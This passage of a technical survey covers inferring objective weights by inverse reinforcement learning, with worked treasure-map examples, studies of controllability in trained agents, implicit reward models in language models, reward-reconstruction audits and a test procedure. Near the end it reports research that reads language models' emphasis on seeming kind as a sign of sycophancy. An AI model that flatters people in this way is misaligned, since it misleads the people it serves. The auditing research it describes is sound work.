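Even when the list of objectives is complete, the demonstrator may not combine them as a weighted sum. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* gives an example with three options, whose returns on two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). No option beats (1, 1) on one objective without losing on the other, yet no weights make it optimal. Equal weights come closest, but (1, 1) still scores half a unit less than the other two options.

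A demonstrator who multiplies the two returns would choose (1, 1) every time. An assistant that acted on the equal weights would pick (3, 0) or (0, 3), the worst available outcomes for this demonstrator, who values both at zero.

An empty weight range is the obvious warning sign, but mistakes can also cause one. An analyst can first check whether another option, or a random mix of options, is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A single option meets this test for a wasteful trip, but only a mix does for (1, 1), such as an even chance of (3, 0) and (0, 3), which averages 1.5 on each objective. The analyst can also look at repeated choices, since random slips should vary, whereas a demonstrator who picks the same unsupported option in every episode probably prefers it.

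A non-linear utility can also go unnoticed. Suppose a pilot wants at least 100 units of treasure and, beyond that, only cares about getting home quickly. On the treasure map, this pilot always sails to the treasure worth 112, and a linear utility with x between 1/6 and 1/5 explains every trip.

Doubling the value of every treasure distinguishes the two pilots. The pilot who values each step at between 4 and 5 units should sail 14 steps to the treasure now worth 232. The pilot with the target of 100 stops after 5 steps, at the treasure now worth 116.

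If the demonstrator can answer questions, the observer can also allow "I can't compare these" as an answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats this answer as evidence of a conflict between objectives, whereas the common practice is to attribute it to irrationality and discard it. In the paper's model, the answer is more likely when one trajectory is better on some objectives and worse on others. If such answers cluster where the objectives conflict, they suggest that the person has no single w to recover. They also make fitting harder because, as Drago and colleagues prove, with two or more objectives no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a log-likelihood concave in the utility differences.

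## Results on trained agents compared with human demonstrators

Most accuracy figures for weight estimators come from tests on trained agents, whose training weights the experimenter knows. Observers have different kinds of access to agents and people, and agents and people make different kinds of mistakes, so good results on agents may not carry over to people.

### What access to an agent adds

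An observer can choose where a trained agent starts, run it as often as necessary, and often read its action probabilities directly. In the maximum-entropy example, the weights followed from the odds in two cells, but in one of them the pilot turned towards the treasure worth 122 only once in 27,000 visits. So rare a turn is hard to estimate by watching, but if the pilot were a trained agent, one call to its program would give the probability.

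Such tiny probabilities can be inaccurate, because the agent rarely tries the action during training, which leaves few chances to correct them. If a network makes that turn 150 times too likely, the same two equations give a treasure weight of x = 0.234 instead of 0.22, and an inverse temperature of β = 5.8 instead of 10. This error leaves the estimate of x usable but makes the estimate of β unusable.

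Trained agents also have their own sources of error. Training may stop too early. An agent with x = 0.25 that has found the trip to 112 but not the better one to 116 will sail to 112 every time, so repeating the run will not reveal its true weight. A network only approximates the values it learns. At x = 0.22, in the cell directly above 112, turning down is worth 23.86 and going on to 116 is worth 23.96, so an error of half a percent can reverse the choice. Agents can also make mistakes in unfamiliar states.

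Exploration adds another kind of noise, because many training programs take a random action in, say, 5% of steps. At that rate, about half of all 14-step trips include at least one random action. The softmax models handle this noise incorrectly, as they did for the pilot who made one trip in five at random. Switching exploration off before recording avoids the problem but may leave a deterministic policy whose gradients vanish.

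An experimenter can't reset a person the way they can reset a trained agent. Someone who repeats a trip a hundred times remembers the earlier trips, improves and gets bored, so the hundredth trip is not a fresh sample of the same behaviour.

### Training weights, behavioural weights and predictions

The "true weights" of a trained agent can mean the weights used in training, the weights that best describe its behaviour or the weights that best predict what it will do in new situations, and these can all differ. The agent that never found the trip to 116 was trained with a weight of 0.25, but only weights between 1/6 and 1/5 describe what it does. An estimate of 0.18 fits this behaviour, but it would count as a failure of the estimator if squared error were calculated from the training weights.

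Which weight better predicts the agent's behaviour on a new map depends on whether the experimenter retrains it there. Suppose the new map offers a detour that yields 3.5 units of treasure per extra step. At x = 0.25 the penalty for a step equals 3 units of treasure, so the detour is worth taking. At x = 0.18 the penalty is about 4.6 units, so it isn't. If the experimenter retrains the agent on the new map, 0.25 is probably the better guess, because the reward still uses it. If the experimenter moves the old network to the new map unchanged, both weights might fail to predict its choice.

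### Agents that do not follow their weights

A weight-conditioned policy makes it possible to measure how well behaviour follows the training weights. Controllability is the term that de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, use for the degree to which a change in w changes behaviour as intended. They trained a weight-conditioned version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on Tetris, Snake and a team battle game (MOBA). They used 30 random seeds per game and selected the best runs. They then tested 30 evenly spaced weight vectors and calculated the rank correlation between the weight on each objective and the return on it:

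| Game | Highest correlation | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos, 0.87 | Dropping pieces, 0.73 | Rotating pieces, 0.70 |
| Snake | Death, 0.96 | Food, −0.16 | Corpses, −0.66 |
| MOBA | Experience, 0.74 | Death, 0.52 | Towers, 0.06 |

A value of 1 means the return always rises with the weight. In Snake, a higher weight on the corpse objective tended to produce a lower return on that objective. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the reward design, the training process or the environment's structure could cause such failures.

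Rank correlation is not a strict test of optimality. With three objectives, raising one weight usually changes the ratio of the other two as well. A stricter test follows from the definition of an optimal policy. Let V be the return vector of the best policy for w, and V′ that of the best policy for w′. Then w·V ≥ w·V′ and w′·V′ ≥ w′·V, and adding the two inequalities gives

(w − w′)·(V − V′) ≥ 0

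If two runs violate this inequality by more than sampling noise can explain, at least one was not optimal for its weights, and no estimator that assumes optimality can recover both weight vectors. The inequality also implies that an optimal agent's return on an objective never falls as that objective's weight rises, provided the ratio of the other weights stays fixed. A correlation of −0.66 therefore probably reflects poor training.

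Standard benchmarks can miss this. Hypervolume, a common score, measures how much of the space of possible returns an agent's solutions match or beat. In the MOBA, ordinary PPO scored 1.33 even though it receives no weights, while the weight-conditioned agent scored 0.37. In Snake, both agents had the same average cosine similarity between weights and returns, 0.78. If the Snake agent with the inverted response supplied DWPI's simulated demonstrations, the predictor would learn that response too.

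### Training weights that change

Some training programs have no fixed weights to recover. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems, with accuracy, conciseness and clarity as the objectives. In one of their methods, the weights start out equal, and each training step updates them by

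wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(c gᵢ·(g₁ + g₂ + g₃))

and then divides them by their sum. Here gᵢ is the gradient of the return on objective i, and c controls the speed. An objective gains weight relative to the others if its gradient is large and points in a similar direction to theirs.

With Qwen3-8B, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2. Most of the lost weight went to accuracy, whose weight grew throughout training. The starting weights, the final weights and their average over the run all differ. They mainly reflect how much the model still had to learn about each objective, not priorities that anyone chose.

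Even fixed training weights can be a poor guide to behaviour. For comparison, Lu, Wang and colleagues trained models with the weight on conciseness fixed at three levels, in two sets of experiments with different training settings. The table gives the average response length in tokens for three training algorithms:

| Algorithm and experiment | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.33 | Weight 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
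| GRPO, first | 701 | 687 | 650 |
| GRPO, second | 831 | 861 | 842 |
| REINFORCE, first | 837 | 872 | 676 |
| REINFORCE, second | 1,375 | 1,336 | 1,361 |
| RLOO, first | 677 | 720 | 565 |
| RLOO, second | 1,100 | 847 | 824 |

Only two of the six rows show length falling steadily as the weight rises. Under GRPO and REINFORCE, the training settings made more difference than the weights. Part of the reason may be that the program scores conciseness as either 0 or 1, so shortening a response that already passes doesn't raise its score.

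### Weights from a language model's probabilities

For language models, the usual training objective suggests a direct way to calculate the weights. Reinforcement learning typically rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. Let q be a prompt, y a response, r(q, y) the vector of the objectives' scores and π₀ the reference model. For each prompt, training maximises

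E[w·r(q, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

where 1/β is the size of the penalty. Now define a candidate policy

π*(y | q) = π₀(y | q) exp(βw·r(q, y)) / Z(q)

where Z(q) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

(1/β) log Z(q) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. It has the same form as the relative-entropy model, with the reference model as the baseline. Taking logarithms gives

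ℓ(q, y) = log π(y | q) − log π₀(y | q) = βw·r(q, y) − log Z(q)

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls this log-ratio, multiplied by the penalty, an implicit reward model. The unknown Z(q) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when an analyst compares two of them:

ℓ(q, y) − ℓ(q, y′) = βw·(r(q, y) − r(q, y′))

Suppose a model gives these log-ratios for three responses to the same prompt:

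| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | −5.3 |

A and B differ only in brevity, where a gain of 0.4 raises the log-ratio by 1.2, so βw₂ = 1.2/0.4 = 3. Going from C to B adds 1 to correctness, subtracts 0.3 from brevity and raises the log-ratio by 6.1, so βw₁ = 6.1 + 0.3 × 3 = 7. The data determine only the products βw₁ and βw₂. Since the weights sum to 1, β must be 10, so the weights are 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on brevity.

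With many prompts, the analyst subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and log-ratios, then fits βw by least squares. This requires no forward solve and only one pass per response through each of the two models.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses the same identity to predict the result of training. It combines the log-ratios of models trained on different rewards to imitate a model trained on a new reward. When the new reward was a weighted sum of the old ones, the combination achieved most of the gain from training, often with errors comparable to those of a second training run. This supports the identity as a practical approximation, although the work does not test the recovery of unknown weights.

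### When the regression fails

The identity holds exactly only for a fully optimised model. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 models from Qwen3-0.6B, each on a different reward, and found that the models' log-ratios varied in about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. If the identity had held exactly, the two numbers would have been equal. The trained models were more alike than their rewards, which makes it harder to tell which reward produced a given model.

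Some training algorithms discard the scale of the rewards. GRPO, for example, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt and divides the differences by their spread. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.7 and brevity 0.3, but the responses to one prompt differ only in correctness and the responses to another differ only in brevity, by the same amount. After the division, both differences have the same effect on training, so a regression on these two prompts would estimate equal weights. Only prompts where both objectives vary can reveal the trade-off between them. DPO, which learns from ranked pairs of responses, also loses information about scale.

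Without a penalty, nothing makes the log-ratios settle at values proportional to the weighted scores. Lu, Wang and colleagues left the penalty out of their method with changing weights, so the regression does not apply to it. If the analyst uses a copy of the model from too early in training as the reference, the log-ratios will also include everything the model learned between that copy and the correct one.

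Rare tokens can also distort the fit. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, treated the difference between two models' log-probabilities as a reward and found that low-probability tokens made the raw values hard to use. They multiplied each difference by the token's average probability under the two models. Without this correction, a token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million counts about ten times as much as one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4. But the multiplied differences are no longer linear in the objectives' scores, so an analyst estimating w should instead use the average probabilities to weight the observations in the regression.

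A missing objective can also bias the weights, as with other methods. Testing the fit on new responses can help detect this. Hamidieh and colleagues use a similar check, the share of variation explained in held-out data, to decide whether their existing models can represent a new reward. A low share means the listed objectives do not explain how training changed the model. A high share is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a missing objective that is correlated with a listed one would not reduce it.

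### Studies that reconstruct a whole reward model

Other work on language models tries to recover the reward itself. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then fitted a new reward to pairs of outputs, one non-toxic from the trained model and one toxic from the original. The new reward was a linear function of the original model's internal representation of the text, and they chose its coefficients with a maximum-margin method.

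The reconstructed rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also used them to train new models and measured the probability of toxic output:

| Stage | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the original reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
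| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging. The larger model's toxicity hardly changed under the original reward, so matching its toxicity means little. Accuracy is also weak evidence about what the models learned in training, because the pairs contrasted non-toxic with toxic text. Fitting to those pairs could have produced a good toxicity detector even if training had rewarded something else.

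The fit did not determine a unique reward. Each of 60 passes through the data produced a different one, and several separated the sentences about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this ambiguity with a Bayesian method. It also uses a linear reward on internal features and pairs each response from the trained model with one from a baseline model. A logistic formula gives the probability that the trained model's response has the higher reward. A variational method estimates the posterior in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

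For toxicity, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's response higher in 75.2% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model and 77.3% with an 8-billion-parameter model. For helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. Training on the first round's reward produced incoherent fragments that contained no toxic words. Training on rewards from later rounds avoided this and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did.

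Five rounds made the posterior much narrower than a single round did, but accuracy was similar, at about 76% and 75%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in five batches or one, so if both versions used the same pairs, the extra narrowing must come from the approximation. A narrow posterior can also be wrong, as it was for the pilot whose β the analyst overestimated. The posterior was more useful for detecting unusual inputs. Its variance distinguished outputs with irrelevant inserted keywords from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier.

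Neither study estimates weights on known objectives, and Bou and colleagues list audits with several objectives as future work. Their type of data would be suitable. Suppose one response comes from a trained model that satisfies the log-ratio identity, the other comes from its reference model, and the observer doesn't know which is which. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y came from the trained model is

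1 / (1 + exp(−βw·(r(q, y) − r(q, y′))))

This is the logistic formula that Bou and colleagues use, with known scores instead of internal features. An analyst could therefore estimate βw from samples alone, without the models' probabilities. Accuracy would stay below 100% even with the correct weights, because the two models often produce similar responses.

### Value trade-offs in language models and people

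Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, do estimate weights on named objectives. They use a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues developed for people in 2020. In each scenario, a speaker has to comment on something like a friend's cake, which the speaker privately rates from one to five stars. The speaker picks one of eight phrases, such as "not amazing", by a softmax over a weighted sum of three utilities:

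- informational: how well a listener could infer the true rating
- social: the rating that the listener would infer, since a higher one is more pleasant to hear
- presentational: how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project

A Bayesian sampler estimates the three weights, the projected balance and the softmax's inverse temperature from the frequency of each answer.

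Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. On a scale from 0 (fully social) to 1 (fully informational), a small reasoning budget raised the projected balance by 0.23 and a medium budget by 0.21. On held-out answers, the fitted parameters had a mean squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for random ones. These answers came from the same combinations of models and instructions as the fitted ones, so the test shows that the weights describe behaviour but not that they predict choices in new situations.

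They also followed two openly available models through training with each combination of two preference datasets and two algorithms. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model had more lasting effects than the dataset or the algorithm. This is further evidence that behavioural weights do not come only from the reward used in the last stage of training.

The true weights are unknown for both the language models and the people, but the experimenters could tell either group to be informative, kind or both. This allows a partial test of the inferred weights, because each instruction should shift them in a predictable direction. In people, the informational and social weights shifted as instructed. In language models, the informational weight did too, and the projected balance moved further than in people. But when the models were told to make the listener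 feel good, the presentational weight increased most, and the social weight was low.

Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a signature of sycophancy. It could also mean that the fit cannot reliably distinguish wanting to be kind from wanting to seem kind. They acknowledge that the parameters of such a complex model may be hard to estimate. The rating scale also complicates the comparison with humans. The original study used ratings from zero to three hearts, and social utility is measured in rating points, so changing the scale can change the social weight even if the behaviour is equivalent.

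These studies differ in what they estimate and in what they can check it against:

| Work | What it estimates | Available comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Whole reward, from internal features | Original toxicity classifier |
| Bou and colleagues | Posterior over a whole reward, from internal features | Original toxicity or helpfulness reward |
| Murthy and colleagues | Weights on three named utilities | Instructions and human results |
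| Hamidieh and colleagues | Weights for combining trained models | Model trained on the new reward |

The taxi and arm-movement studies also had no known true weights to compare the recovered weights with. Trained agents do have known weights, but testing on them can make a method look better than it is, because the agents' design may match the method's assumptions. For example, an agent trained with an entropy bonus approximately follows the maximum-entropy model by construction, but there is no such reason to expect a person to follow it.

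### A test procedure

A test should start with a case where the answer is certain, then change one condition at a time so that we can identify the cause of each new failure.

1. **Recover known weights.** On the treasure map, compute exact optimal trips for 20 values of x, two in each of the ten regions. An exact method should place every estimate in the correct region. Run a control that ignores the demonstrations and always returns equal weights, since any useful method has to beat it.
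2. **Change the algorithm.** Replace the exact planner with trained agents, using at least two algorithms and several random seeds. Before scoring the estimates, check that each pair of agents satisfies (w − w′)·(V − V′) ≥ 0. If a pair does not, compare the estimates with the agents' behaviour as well as with the training weights. The variation between seeds shows how precisely the training weights determine behaviour.
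3. **Change the noise.** Return to the exact planner and add softmax choices with different values of β, then random trips, then a pilot who looks only nine steps ahead. Do not adjust the estimator to match. Check how often its intervals still contain the true weight, because a method can be wrong and also report too little uncertainty.
4. **Change the environment.** Estimate the weights on one map and predict choices on another, with new starting points, different treasure values or all the treasures at one depth. Test both the original agent and one retrained on the new map.

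An experimenter could first train a small language model on 0.7 times correctness plus 0.3 times brevity, with a known penalty and an algorithm that preserves the scale of the rewards. If the regression recovers these weights, they can switch to GRPO, remove the penalty and try new kinds of prompt, one change at a time.

An experimenter can pay human demonstrators by a known formula, such as 1 cent gained per unit of treasure and 3 cents lost per step. This formula corresponds to x = 0.25 and serves the same purpose as an agent's training weights. But someone who also finds each step as unpleasant as losing another cent would behave as if x were 0.20, so an estimate of 0.20 would describe that person correctly even though it differs from the formula. The experimenter can test this explanation by raising the charge to 5 cents per step. If the personal dislike stays the same, the estimate should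 fall to about 0.14.
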